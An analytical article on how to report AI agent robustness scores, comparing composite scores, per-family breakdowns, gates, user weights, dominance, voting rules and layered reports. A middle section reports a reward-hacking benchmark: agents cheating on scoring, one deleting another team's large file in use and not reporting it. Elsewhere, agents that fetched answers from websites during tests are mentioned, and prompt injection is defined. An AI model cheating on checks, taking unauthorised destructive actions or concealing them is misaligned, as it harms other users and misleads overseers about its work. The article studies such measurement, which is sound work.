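| 3rd | 80.0% | 2nd | 4th (tied) |
| 7th | 50.3% | 1st | 1st |

The first-place agent leads narrowly, averaging 0.867 across the published components against 0.863 for the second-place agent. The most robust agent completes only about half of its tasks, which is possible because the robustness score is built from retention ratios.

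Separate pages cover robustness on each set of tasks, and there the default order can mislead. Princeton University's *Robustness on GAIA* lists agents by their robustness score on GAIA's research questions:

| | First place | Fourth place |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness score | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Accuracy | 37.8% | 74.7% |
| Retention ratio for reworded questions | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Reworded questions answered correctly | 35% | 70% |

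The last row is accuracy multiplied by the retention ratio. The agent in fourth place answers twice as many reworded questions as the one in first. Princeton University's *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)* likewise ranks an agent with 44.6% accuracy second and one with 83.1% eighth. Both pages also compare baseline accuracy with perturbed accuracy, which is more useful to a buyer than the ranking.

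The tracker is also out of date for choosing among the latest models. The newest models it lists are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, while models such as GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026. Princeton University's *HAL*, the wider agent leaderboard that links to the tracker, has paused adding new models.

The AgentRobustBench leaderboard in Zhou and colleagues' paper sorts models by a composite score, the share of perturbed runs they get right. It also gives the clean score and one score for each of the four perturbation families, but no scores for the 22 perturbation types. The column names make the leaderboard harder to understand, since few buyers would guess that "Reward Acc." is the score with misleading tool information.

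The leaderboard lists composite scores to four decimal places, with Qwen3-14B first at 0.5292 and MUA-RL-32B second at 0.5273. Zhou and colleagues give margins of error in their results but not on the leaderboard, so its readers can't tell that the top two models are tied.

A reader who looks only at the top rows would also miss o4-mini, which ranks fifth on the composite but second when tool information is misleading. It solves 38% of tasks in that condition, while Qwen3-14B solves 28% and ties for ninth.

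HELM, a broad set of language model tests from Stanford University, has changed how it ranks models. Its early leaderboards used mean win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on a test, averaged over the tests. HELM Capabilities, a version launched in 2025, uses mean score instead.

The fictional airline agents A and B both average 74, but B scores higher in three of the four families, so B's win rate against A is 75% and A's is 25%. B would keep its 75% even if it failed every task with a misleading description, because a win rate ignores the size of each win or loss. A model's win rate also depends on which other models are in the table, so it can change when another model is added. A mean score avoids both problems, although it can still hide a failure in a single family.

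Two widely quoted indices combine capability tests, not robustness tests. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of benchmark scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a statistical model to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and each AI model's capability, so it can compare AI models tested on different benchmarks, which a plain average can't do fairly. This method relies on the assumption that one underlying ability explains most of the results. That assumption is reasonable for general capability but doubtful for robustness, since retention ratios under different perturbations are often only weakly related.

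### From 25 scenarios to one headline

Test results reported in December 2026 show how much detail can be lost before results reach the news. Gray Swan, a security company, publishes its safety test results in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system through a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. The benchmark tests for cheating, not robustness, but it raises the same reporting problem because it averages 25 scenarios into one score.

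Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a scenario in which an agent was asked to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats and averages it over the 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%.

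Each of these averages could result from very different patterns of behaviour. A mean of 0.8% over 25 scenarios could come from an agent that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario (25 × 0.8) and never in the other 24. A mean of 4.1% could come from an agent that always cheats in one scenario and almost never in the others. Two models that both average 4.1% could therefore cheat in different scenarios. For a company whose work resembles one of the scenarios, the average could be far higher or lower than the agent's cheating rate in that scenario.

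The tracker's front page gives only the averages. Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data, but it releases the data behind its charts. Faisal reports that the full results are free to download by model and by environment. The 25 scenarios take place in 11 environments, so even a result for one environment combines about two scenarios on average.

News headlines then summarised the averages again, by company:

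- Faisal's headline states that OpenAI and Anthropic agents cheat far less than their rivals.
- A Ukrainian news site makes the same comparison in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).
- A Chinese finance site reports that the two companies' models did best in 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).
- Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, refers to the two companies' "newest models", above the question "The end of reward hacking?"

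The word "newest" matters because Claude Opus 5, an older Anthropic model, cheated in 14.1% of runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. Someone who chose by company name could pick the model that cheated more. On Cawley's question, two of the 20 models cheated in more than half of their runs.

Faisal quotes an interview from the news site TechCrunch, and InternetUA uses TechCrunch's images, so the four headlines are not independent readings of the data.

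Faisal's article keeps much more of the detail. It gives the number of scenarios, environments and repeats, and a margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 that runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. It mentions that the ranking changes on another benchmark, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the strongest there. But Faisal mistakenly writes that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios. The figure refers to runs, since 0.8% of 25 scenarios would be a fifth of one scenario.

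The average is still a reasonable choice for a news story. Readers who want to know whether current agents cheat can learn from it that some rarely do and others do so constantly. But people choosing an agent are likely to see the same number, and they need at least the results for the environments closest to their own.

### Do people who choose AI systems rely on benchmarks?

For *More than Marketing? On the Information Value of AI Benchmarks for Practitioners*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people who had used benchmarks in their work or had decided against using them. The interviewees generally took benchmark scores as a sign of how models compare, but differed on whether the scores were enough to act on. Academic researchers mostly found public benchmarks suitable for measuring progress. People who built products or worked on policy often found benchmarks, including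 those their own organisations had made for specific tasks, inadequate for important decisions.

Their main complaints were that benchmarks had unclear goals and didn't reflect real use. A breakdown by perturbation family only partly addresses these complaints. It shows a product team where an agent fails, but the results may still come from tasks unlike the team's own.

The reasons interviewees gave are more useful than the proportions, because 19 interviews can't show how common each view is. The study also covered AI benchmarks in general and didn't test whether people make better choices with a composite score or a breakdown. Interviewees may also have misremembered what they looked at.

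There is some direct evidence that a few expert readers examine the parts closely. Princeton University thanks four outsiders who independently reported an error in the score for outcome consistency, which measures how steadily an agent succeeds or fails at the same task. The original formula gave 0 to any task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five got 0 instead of (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

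Nobody could have found this mistake from the overall score. Outcome consistency is one-third of consistency, which is one-third of reliability, so for a task like this one the correction adds only 0.04 to the composite. Publishing the components and their formulas made the check possible, which benefits everyone who relies on the composite, even those who never look at the parts. But four people writing in about an error is weak evidence of how ordinary buyers use the scores.

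### Colleges, hospitals and food

Researchers in other fields have measured how the presentation of quality information affects choices. *Salience in Quality Disclosure* (Luca and Smith, 2013) compared how college applicants responded to the same kind of information in two formats. It used the college rankings in the magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, which ranked some groups of colleges and listed others alphabetically.

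Moving up one place raised a college's applications by about 1% when the magazine printed explicit ranks. The underlying rank had no effect when the magazine listed colleges alphabetically. Applicants apparently didn't work out the order themselves, even though they had the quality data and the method for calculating the ranking.

This is probably the most relevant of the outside studies, because choosing a college is an expensive decision that people have months to make. Even with so much at stake, applicants didn't reconstruct the ranking from its parts. This suggests that many readers of an agent leaderboard will accept the order they see, so a default sort by retention ratio could steer them towards agents that solve few tasks. The comparison isn't exact, because a company can try several agents before committing to one, which applicants can't do with colleges.

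In *Less Is More in Presenting Quality Information to Consumers*, Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2007) ran three experiments in which people chose between hospitals using comparative information. Participants understood the information better and made better-informed choices when the display contained only the most important measures or made their meaning easier to see, for example by having a higher number always mean better quality. People who were less comfortable with numbers benefited most.

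Engineers who choose AI agents are probably more comfortable with numbers than the average hospital patient, so cutting a table from twelve columns to three may help them less. It could also hurt them if the deleted columns contain the failure that matters to them. The advice about the direction of the numbers is easy to follow and should apply to everyone, but agent leaderboards don't always follow it. The Princeton tracker has a column headed "Harm" in which a higher number means less harm, because Rabanser and colleagues define the score as one minus the average severity of violations. A buyer in a hurry could easily read 0.88 as worse than 0.47.

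Some food labels summarise a product in one overall grade, while others show fat, sugar and salt separately. In *Effects of Front-of-Pack Labels on the Nutritional Quality of Supermarket Food Purchases*, Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2021) tested four labels in 60 French supermarkets, labelling 1,266 products and analysing about 1.7 million purchases.

The most effective label was Nutri-Score, which gives each product a single letter and colour. It raised purchases of the healthiest third of products in each category by 14% but didn't reduce purchases of the others. The nutritional quality of the labelled food people bought improved by 2.5%. The four labels' effects were on average 17 times smaller than those in comparable laboratory studies.

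The result supports using summaries for quick decisions, but the measure of success favoured Nutri-Score. The researchers judged purchases with the nutritional formula that Nutri-Score is based on, which was developed for the UK's Food Standards Agency. A shopper with high blood pressure might do better with a label that shows salt separately, but an overall nutrition score wouldn't fully capture that benefit. A trial of agent leaderboards would have the same flaw if it counted a choice as good whenever the buyer picked the agent with the highest composite score. A fairer trial would ask buyers to choose an agent for a given job, then measure how often that agent failed at it.

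Participants in a laboratory are asked to look at the labels, while shoppers are also thinking about other things. Similarly, an experiment in which engineers study a robustness table for ten minutes would probably exaggerate how much the table affects a real purchase, which also depends on price, speed and existing contracts.

### What different readers need

Readers drawing up a shortlist have the best reason to start with a composite score, because they are trying to discard clearly weaker agents, and small ranking errors do little harm if the shortlist is long enough. On the Princeton tracker, the top six agents have reliability scores between 0.84 and 0.87, and the next has 0.80. That gap makes six a reasonable place to stop, whereas a shortlist of two would depend on differences of about 0.01. The score should also reflect how many tasks the agents solve, since the agent ranked most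 robust on GAIA answers fewer than 40% of the questions correctly.

A buyer choosing an agent for a particular job needs the score for each perturbation, and preferably new tests on the buyer's own tasks. The interviews with product teams support this, as does the fact that a composite score can hide a low score on one perturbation. But no experiment described here shows that buyers who see the separate scores end up with better agents. A long table could also lead a buyer to give too much weight to one striking but unreliable result.

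The right level of detail depends partly on whether a person checks the agent's work. Researchers at Princeton University distinguish agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. Moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant if a programmer reviews every change it proposes, and the programmer may need little more than an overall score. But a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures isn't acceptable for an agent that changes customers' bookings without review, and the buyer needs to know when the agent will fail.

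Developers debugging an agent need more detail than either format provides. A family score can direct them to the right component, as when a failure record led Zheng and colleagues to add plain aliases for disguised tool names. But the cause is often visible only in records of individual runs. The Princeton team found that its own agent software failed every GAIA task with a certain type of spreadsheet file because a software component was missing, which lowered its scores. In other runs, the agent went straight to websites that hosted the answers, which could raise scores. Neither an average nor a table of perturbation families would have explained these effects.

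Regulators mostly need to know whether a system meets a minimum standard, and a good average can't establish that. The Princeton researchers recommend minimum levels of consistency and safety before deployment, by analogy with aviation, but they don't propose figures. The policy interviewees in Hardy and colleagues' study had doubts about using benchmarks for substantive decisions at all, and the number of runs needed partly supports those doubts. If an agent succeeds in 29 independent runs out of 29, a regulator can be about 95% confident that its true success rate is at least 90%. It is easy to arrange 29 runs, but 90% is a low standard for dangerous actions.

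Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial safety standard whose strictest level requires the probability of a dangerous failure to be below 1 in 100,000. To show this with 95% confidence from test runs alone, a tester would need about 300,000 independent runs without a dangerous failure. HAL lists a total of 26,597 runs across nine benchmarks. A breakdown of current test results can therefore show that an agent is unfit for a dangerous job, but it falls far short of proving that an agent is fit. A regulator would also need other evidence, such as limits on what the agent can do and reports of incidents after deployment.

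A composite works well for tracking progress over time, provided that the tests and formula stay the same or the testers recalculate old scores. The academic interviewees were fairly content with benchmarks for this purpose. The overall reliability score makes it easy to see, for instance, that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA, although they were more accurate.

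The components change how readers should interpret the score. Recent models have become better at matching their stated confidence to their average accuracy, but they haven't consistently become better at predicting which tasks they will fail, and on some tests they have become worse. If an agent succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence on every one, its average confidence matches its success rate perfectly, but this doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

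## Ways to combine a summary with a breakdown

Several short report formats can reveal a failure that doesn't show in the average. The two fictional airline agents can be used to compare these formats. Both average 74%, but agent A scores between 72% and 76% in every perturbation family, while agent B scores about 90% in three families and 26% with misleading descriptions.

### The mean and the worst family

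The simplest format needs only the family scores. The tester prints the mean, then the lowest score and the name of its family:

- A: 74 (lowest: misleading descriptions, 72)
- B: 74 (lowest: misleading descriptions, 26)

Readers can also work out how the agent does elsewhere. With n families, a mean of M and a lowest score of L:

mean of the other families = (nM − L) ÷ (n − 1)

B's mean over its other three families is (4 × 74 − 26) ÷ 3, or 90, so the overall mean and the lowest score are enough to show that B is strong in general and very weak in one family. These two numbers tell readers less when there are more families. If an agent has a mean of 88 over 12 families and a lowest score of 26, a second family could still be as low as 30. The lowest of many scores is also low partly by chance, so the tester should report how many runs it is based on.

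*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that checks records of agents' runs. Its overall score is a weighted average of its checks, capped at the lowest score among the checks marked critical. If misleading descriptions were a critical family, A would score 72 and B 26. If only the other three families were critical, B would score 74. The cap prevents good results elsewhere from hiding a critical failure, but once it applies, the other scores have no effect, as with a plain minimum.

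### Gates

A gate is a minimum score that an agent must reach in a family, regardless of its scores in other families. The tester rejects any agent that falls below a minimum and ranks the rest by their mean family score. With a minimum of 50 in every family, A passes and B fails because it scored 26 in one family.

The drawback is that a small change at the threshold can decide the outcome. If B's developer raised the 26 to 49, B would average almost 80 and still fail. One more point would put it first, ahead of A, although it would be hardly more useful. A developer therefore has a strong reason to reach 50 and little reason to go further. Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, found that carmakers responded to thresholds in this way, adjusting fuel-economy ratings just enough to qualify for better treatment under a US tax and labelling rules.

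Chance affects the result most when an agent's true success rate is close to the gate. Suppose the true rate is 55% in all four families, and the tester runs 100 tasks in each. The agent has a 13% chance of scoring below 50 in any one family and, if the results are independent, a 44% chance of failing at least one gate. With 12 families, this rises to about 82%. Testers can reduce the problem by marking scores within the margin of error of the gate as "undecided" and then running more tasks. B's score of 26 would be a clear failure even with 100 tasks.

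Thresholds can also be arbitrary. *AgentStripes* (2026) grades agent projects by maturity, with gates for safety and for basics such as whether the software runs. It set the thresholds by judgement. When it varied them along with the other scoring rules, a median of 10 of the 30 final grades changed, and the two thresholds accounted for nearly all the variation in the number of changes. The evidence behind a gate can also be weak. Of the 22 projects that passed the basics gate, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one item, because nobody ran the agents.

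One way to make a threshold less arbitrary is to calculate the success rate at which using the agent breaks even. If a success saves v and a failure costs c, the agent is worth using in that family when its success rate is above:

break-even rate = c ÷ (c + v)

A gate of 50 therefore suits a job in which a failure does as much harm as a success does good. If a failure does four times as much harm, the gate should be 80, and agent A would fail it in every family. The calculation also shows that the sharp cutoff is artificial, since an agent just below break-even does only slightly more harm than good.

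Some tests use gates for unsafe actions and an average for everything else. *ClawTrack* (2026) scores each task as:

score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)

Safety is 0 if the agent takes an action such as deleting data without permission, and 1 otherwise. Robustness, which here means recovering well from tool errors, has no gate, so an agent that completes a task perfectly but gets 0 for robustness still scores 0.8.

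*Claw-Eval* (2026) uses the same structure and tests other weights for completion, from 0.5 to 1. The ranking by average score hardly changed, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.93. The ranking by how often models passed a task in all three attempts was less stable, with a tau as low as 0.78, probably because a pass depends on a cut-off, so a small change in the weights can turn a pass into a failure.

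A gate can also handle missing results. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) proposes an index of whether agents are ready for release. An agent that lacks evidence for a required part of the index counts as incomplete, and its score stays below the release threshold until the developer supplies that evidence. Under this rule, leaving out the test with misleading descriptions would block B's release instead of raising its average to 90.

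### Weights set by the reader

A leaderboard can publish the family scores and let readers choose the weights, then recalculate the composite and re-rank the agents. *A Discussion on Building Practical NLP Leaderboards* (2021) cites similar proposals from 2020 and 2021 to let users choose which metrics determine the ranking.

An airline that never meets misleading descriptions would give them a weight of zero. B then averages 90 and A averages 74.7, so B leads by 15.3 points. On tasks with misleading descriptions, A leads by 46. If these make up a share m of all disturbed tasks, and the other three disturbances are equally common, the agents tie when:

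46m = 15.3(1 − m)

The solution is m = 0.25, so A is better if misleading descriptions affect more than a quarter of disturbed tasks. If a failure caused by a misleading description is k times as bad as any other failure, the left side becomes 46 × k × m and the threshold becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 3k).

| Relative cost of a failure caused by a misleading description | A is the better choice if misleading descriptions exceed |
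|---|---|
| 1 | 25% of disturbed tasks |
| 5 | 6.3% |
| 10 | 3.2% |
| 20 | 1.6% |

An airline that knows only that misleading descriptions are rare, affecting perhaps one disturbed task in 100, can choose B at any of these costs. But many readers don't know even roughly how often each disturbance occurs, and a company can look for weights that rank its own agent first. A leaderboard should therefore open with default weights and show them beside any ranking that a reader shares.

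Custom weights also reveal information about hidden tests. A reader who puts all the weight on one family learns the score for that family, so repeating this for each family can reveal as much as a full breakdown. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies how large a hidden test must be when people choose both models and weights after seeing earlier answers. It requires an accurate value only for the best model so far, which is easier than scoring every submission accurately.

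### Dominance

A tester can avoid weights by ranking one agent above another only if it dominates the other, meaning it scores at least as high in every family and higher in at least one. This produces a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs unordered. Agents A and B are one such pair, because B leads in three families and A in the fourth.

A third fictional agent, C, makes the limits of this format clearer.

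| Agent | Rewording | Renamed fields | Timeouts | Misleading descriptions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 73 | 76 | 72 | 74 |
| B | 90 | 89 | 91 | 26 | 74 |
| C | 80 | 70 | 72 | 60 | 70.5 |

C has the lowest mean, but neither A nor B dominates it, because C beats A on rewording and B on misleading descriptions. The format would rule out an agent that scored 70 in every family, because A scores higher in all of them.

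The agents that no other agent dominates form the Pareto frontier. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, looked for this frontier in people's votes on pairs of AI answers, collected on Arena up to July 2025. Only three models were on the frontier for coding, mathematics and following instructions. They dropped a model only if another was better on every criterion, a stricter test than usual, so that someone who cares about a single criterion wouldn't lose a model that ties for the best score on it.

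The paper also proposes a way to find the frontier with fewer comparisons. The method compares each model whose status is still undecided with random opponents on each criterion. Once the evidence is strong enough, it confirms that the model belongs on the frontier or drops it, then uses the remaining comparisons on the unclear cases.

Dominance works best with few families. *E Pluribus Unum* (2023), a guide to evaluating recommender systems, warns that the number of undominated models grows exponentially with the number of criteria. If scores on different families were unrelated, one agent would dominate the other in one pair out of eight with four families, and in one out of 2,048 with 12. Agents' scores usually rise and fall together, so dominance is more common in real tables, but one lucky result is enough to keep an agent on the frontier. A tester can limit the effect of luck by ignoring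 leads smaller than the margin of error.

A report can also use the frontier to rank every system. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) gives first place to all systems on the frontier, removes them, gives second place to those on the next frontier, and repeats. In its fictional example with nine systems, five share first place, two share second and two share third. This is a reasonable way to discard weak agents, but a buyer still has to choose among the five tied for first.

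### The range of possible ranks

A tester who can't justify exact weights may still be able to justify limits on them. The tester then calculates each agent's highest and lowest place over all the weights within those limits. If every family must have between 10% and 40% of the weight, the results for A, B and C are:

| Agent | Highest place | Lowest place |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd |
| B | 1st | 3rd |
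| C | 2nd | 3rd |

B comes last when misleading descriptions have 40% of the weight and the other families 20% each. C never comes first. If the weight on misleading descriptions is between 5% and 15%, the order is always B, A, C. The weights on the other three families barely affect whether A or B ranks higher, because B leads A by 15 or 16 points in each.

The result depends on which weights count as reasonable. If any weights are allowed, even C can come first, for instance with 74% of the weight on rewording and 26% on misleading descriptions. Sha and Zhao drew weights at random and found that the leading model changed 19% of the time when the weights varied moderately and 63% when they varied widely.

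Leaving out tests can also change the winner. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 language models on every set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a language-understanding benchmark. The 70 sets produced six different winners.

A tester can report the findings in words instead of a table. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests whether language models adapt how they express certainty, reports that the same four models take the top four places under every scoring rule tested, and that the bottom two never change. It calls the order of the top three "an artefact of the weights". A buyer can therefore rely on the shortlist but not on which model ranks first. But a range of ranks doesn't account for sampling error, so two agents with different ranges may still be too close to tell apart.

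### Voting

Voting rules treat each family as a voter that ranks the agents. For A, B and C, the four rankings are:

| Family | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | B | C | A |
| Renamed fields | B | A | C |
| Timeouts | B | A | C |
| Misleading descriptions | A | C | B |

The Borda rule gives an agent one point for each agent ranked below it in each family. B gets 6 points, A gets 4 and C gets 2. The Condorcet rule compares the agents two at a time and picks the one, if any, that beats each of the others in a majority of families. B beats both A and C by three families to one, so it wins under this rule too.

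Like a win rate, both rules leave out how badly B fails, so a vote can miss a collapse completely, whereas an arithmetic mean dilutes it. B would get the same votes whether it solved 59% of tasks with misleading descriptions or none of them, but its mean would fall from 82 to 67.5, which is below both A's and C's.

A rule that penalises last places doesn't solve this. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight voting rules, including one that favours the system with the fewest last places. A and B each come last once, A with 75% on rewording and B with 26% on misleading descriptions. The rule treats these last places as equal and breaks the tie in favour of B, which has more first places.

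### The case for voting, and what happened on real leaderboards

Voting is useful when scores have different units, such as accuracy and seconds. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation in which multiplying one task's scores by a large enough number ruined the ranking by mean but left the votes unchanged. This advantage matters less for a robustness breakdown, where every family score is a percentage of tasks solved.

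Votes are also harder to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on for its model to rank first, assuming that training on a task makes the model best at it. On a set of 24 reasoning tasks, the typical model needed 13 tasks under the mean and 22 under the mean win rate, which gives the same order as Borda when there are no ties. In a mean, a large gain on one task can make up for many small deficits, but a gain on one task can raise a Borda score only by the number of models overtaken. The same limit applies to losses, which is why Borda hides B's collapse.

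Switching from the mean to voting rules has had varying effects on real leaderboards. Rofin and colleagues applied their rules to SuperGLUE and its predecessor, GLUE. The human baseline rose by up to 13 places on GLUE, and three rules ranked it first on SuperGLUE, where the mean had ranked a model first. Colombo and colleagues found smaller changes on the same two leaderboards, with a Kendall's tau between the Borda and mean rankings of 0.92 and 0.91. Rofin and colleagues report only 0.41 and 0.24 for the same rule. However, they also found that Borda and the mean choose the same seven best and seven worst of 30 systems on GLUE, which is hard to reconcile with their low tau there. The higher figures therefore seem more plausible.

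The choice of method mattered much more when Colombo and colleagues combined rankings of the systems on each test item instead of each task. They compared the mean with two ways of combining these rankings, one of which first combined them within each metric. In eight of nine datasets, each of the three methods put a different system first.

Rofin and colleagues also combined votes with a user's priorities, giving 40% of the weight to performance, 30% to efficiency and 30% to fairness. DeBERTa, which had the best average performance of seven models, no longer came first. With the same weights, DistilBERT won when they combined all the measures in a single vote, and ALBERT won when they first ranked the models within each group of measures, so the winner depended on the voting procedure as well as the user's weights.

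A seller can also choose weights that favor its own system. For 10 of the 22 systems on SuperGLUE, Rofin and colleagues found weights that would make the system a Condorcet winner. For the language model T5, giving two tasks half the weight each and ignoring the rest was enough.

### Arrow's theorem

No voting rule avoids every problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, with at least three candidates, no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking and also meet three conditions:

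- If every voter ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters order those two, not on any other candidate.
- No single voter always decides the result.

Borda breaks the second condition. Suppose three weak agents, each scoring 50 in every family, join A, B and C. A beats all three in four families and gains 12 points, while B beats them in only three families and gains 9. A now leads B by 16 points to 15, although neither agent has changed. A company could exploit this by submitting weak agents that its rival loses to in some families.

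Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect in HELM's results on 57 school and university subjects. In history, they ranked 15 models by accuracy, speed and output length. When they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 but fairly fast, Claude 3 Opus dropped from third to fifth, behind two models it had led. Similar reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

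Comparing agents two at a time meets the second condition, but the results can form a cycle, so that no ranking agrees with all of them. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to a mean, which uses the size of each score as well as the order. But a ranking based on means can still be sensitive to irrelevant changes. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, studied 18 benchmarks, some based on means and some on votes. They made changes that left each task's ranking intact, such as adding random labels, which shrinks the gaps between models. In both groups, the overall ranking was more sensitive to irrelevant changes when the tasks disagreed more.

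### When votes give a consistent ranking

*Beyond Arrow* identifies three patterns that prevent circular results when agents are compared two at a time. The first two also require an odd number of voters.

- The agents fit on a line, such as from small to large, and each voter has one favourite and likes agents less the further they are from it in either direction.
- Any set of agents splits into two groups so that each voter ranks one whole group above the other, though voters may disagree about which group is better.
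- Any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair.

At least one pattern held in all 57 subjects for 46.5% of the combinations of models and metrics that the study tried. The patterns are sufficient but not necessary for majority comparisons to be consistent, and the comparisons were consistent in 94% of individual cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. They were consistent in 100% of cases with three measures of accuracy, and in 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Most combinations had only three to five models, and larger sets fitted the patterns less often.

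If the full ranking isn't consistent, the study advises looking for one model that beats all the others. If there is none, it advises reporting a shortlist, which is the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets in another collection, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had one model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

A consistent ranking can still be dangerous. A, B and C fit the second pattern because every family ranks B either first or last. The majority comparisons give the clear order B, A, C, which puts B first despite its collapse, and that collapse helps create the pattern. Anyone who publishes a ranking by votes should therefore print each agent's lowest family score beside it.

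### Layered reports

A layered report starts with the composite score, followed by scores for each perturbation family, then for each perturbation and severity, and finally the result of every run. Readers can open as much detail as they need. The tester doesn't have to collect new data, as long as they keep the results used to calculate the averages.

The weakness is that many readers will stop at the first layer, so it has to include warnings about serious failures in the layers below. Family scores aren't enough to base these warnings on, because an agent can fail almost completely under one perturbation while its average for the family looks ordinary, as happened in LIBERO-MOR. The tester can instead search the most detailed layer and flag any result that is below half the agent's clean score even after adding the margin of error. With 100 tasks per family, B's score with misleading descriptions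 is about 35% after adding the margin of error, less than half its clean score of 92%, so B gets a warning and A does not.

The last layer lets outsiders apply their own weights, compare agents task by task and find scoring errors. AgentPex, for example, saves the scores and the reasoning behind them in one file per run. Releasing everything would spoil hidden tests, but a tester can publish whether each agent passed each hidden task without publishing the task.

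For A and B, with 100 tasks in each family and one run per task, the first layer could look like this:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without perturbation | 80% | 92% |
| Mean of four families, equal weights | 74% | 74% |
| Lowest family | Misleading descriptions, 72% (±9) | Misleading descriptions, 26% (±9) |
| Other three families | 73–76% | 89–91% |
| Minimum of 50% in every family | Pass | Fail |
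| Better choice if misleading descriptions affect | More than 25% of disturbed tasks, or 6% if those failures cost five times as much | Fewer than that |
| More detail | Each perturbation and severity; all runs | Each perturbation and severity; all runs |
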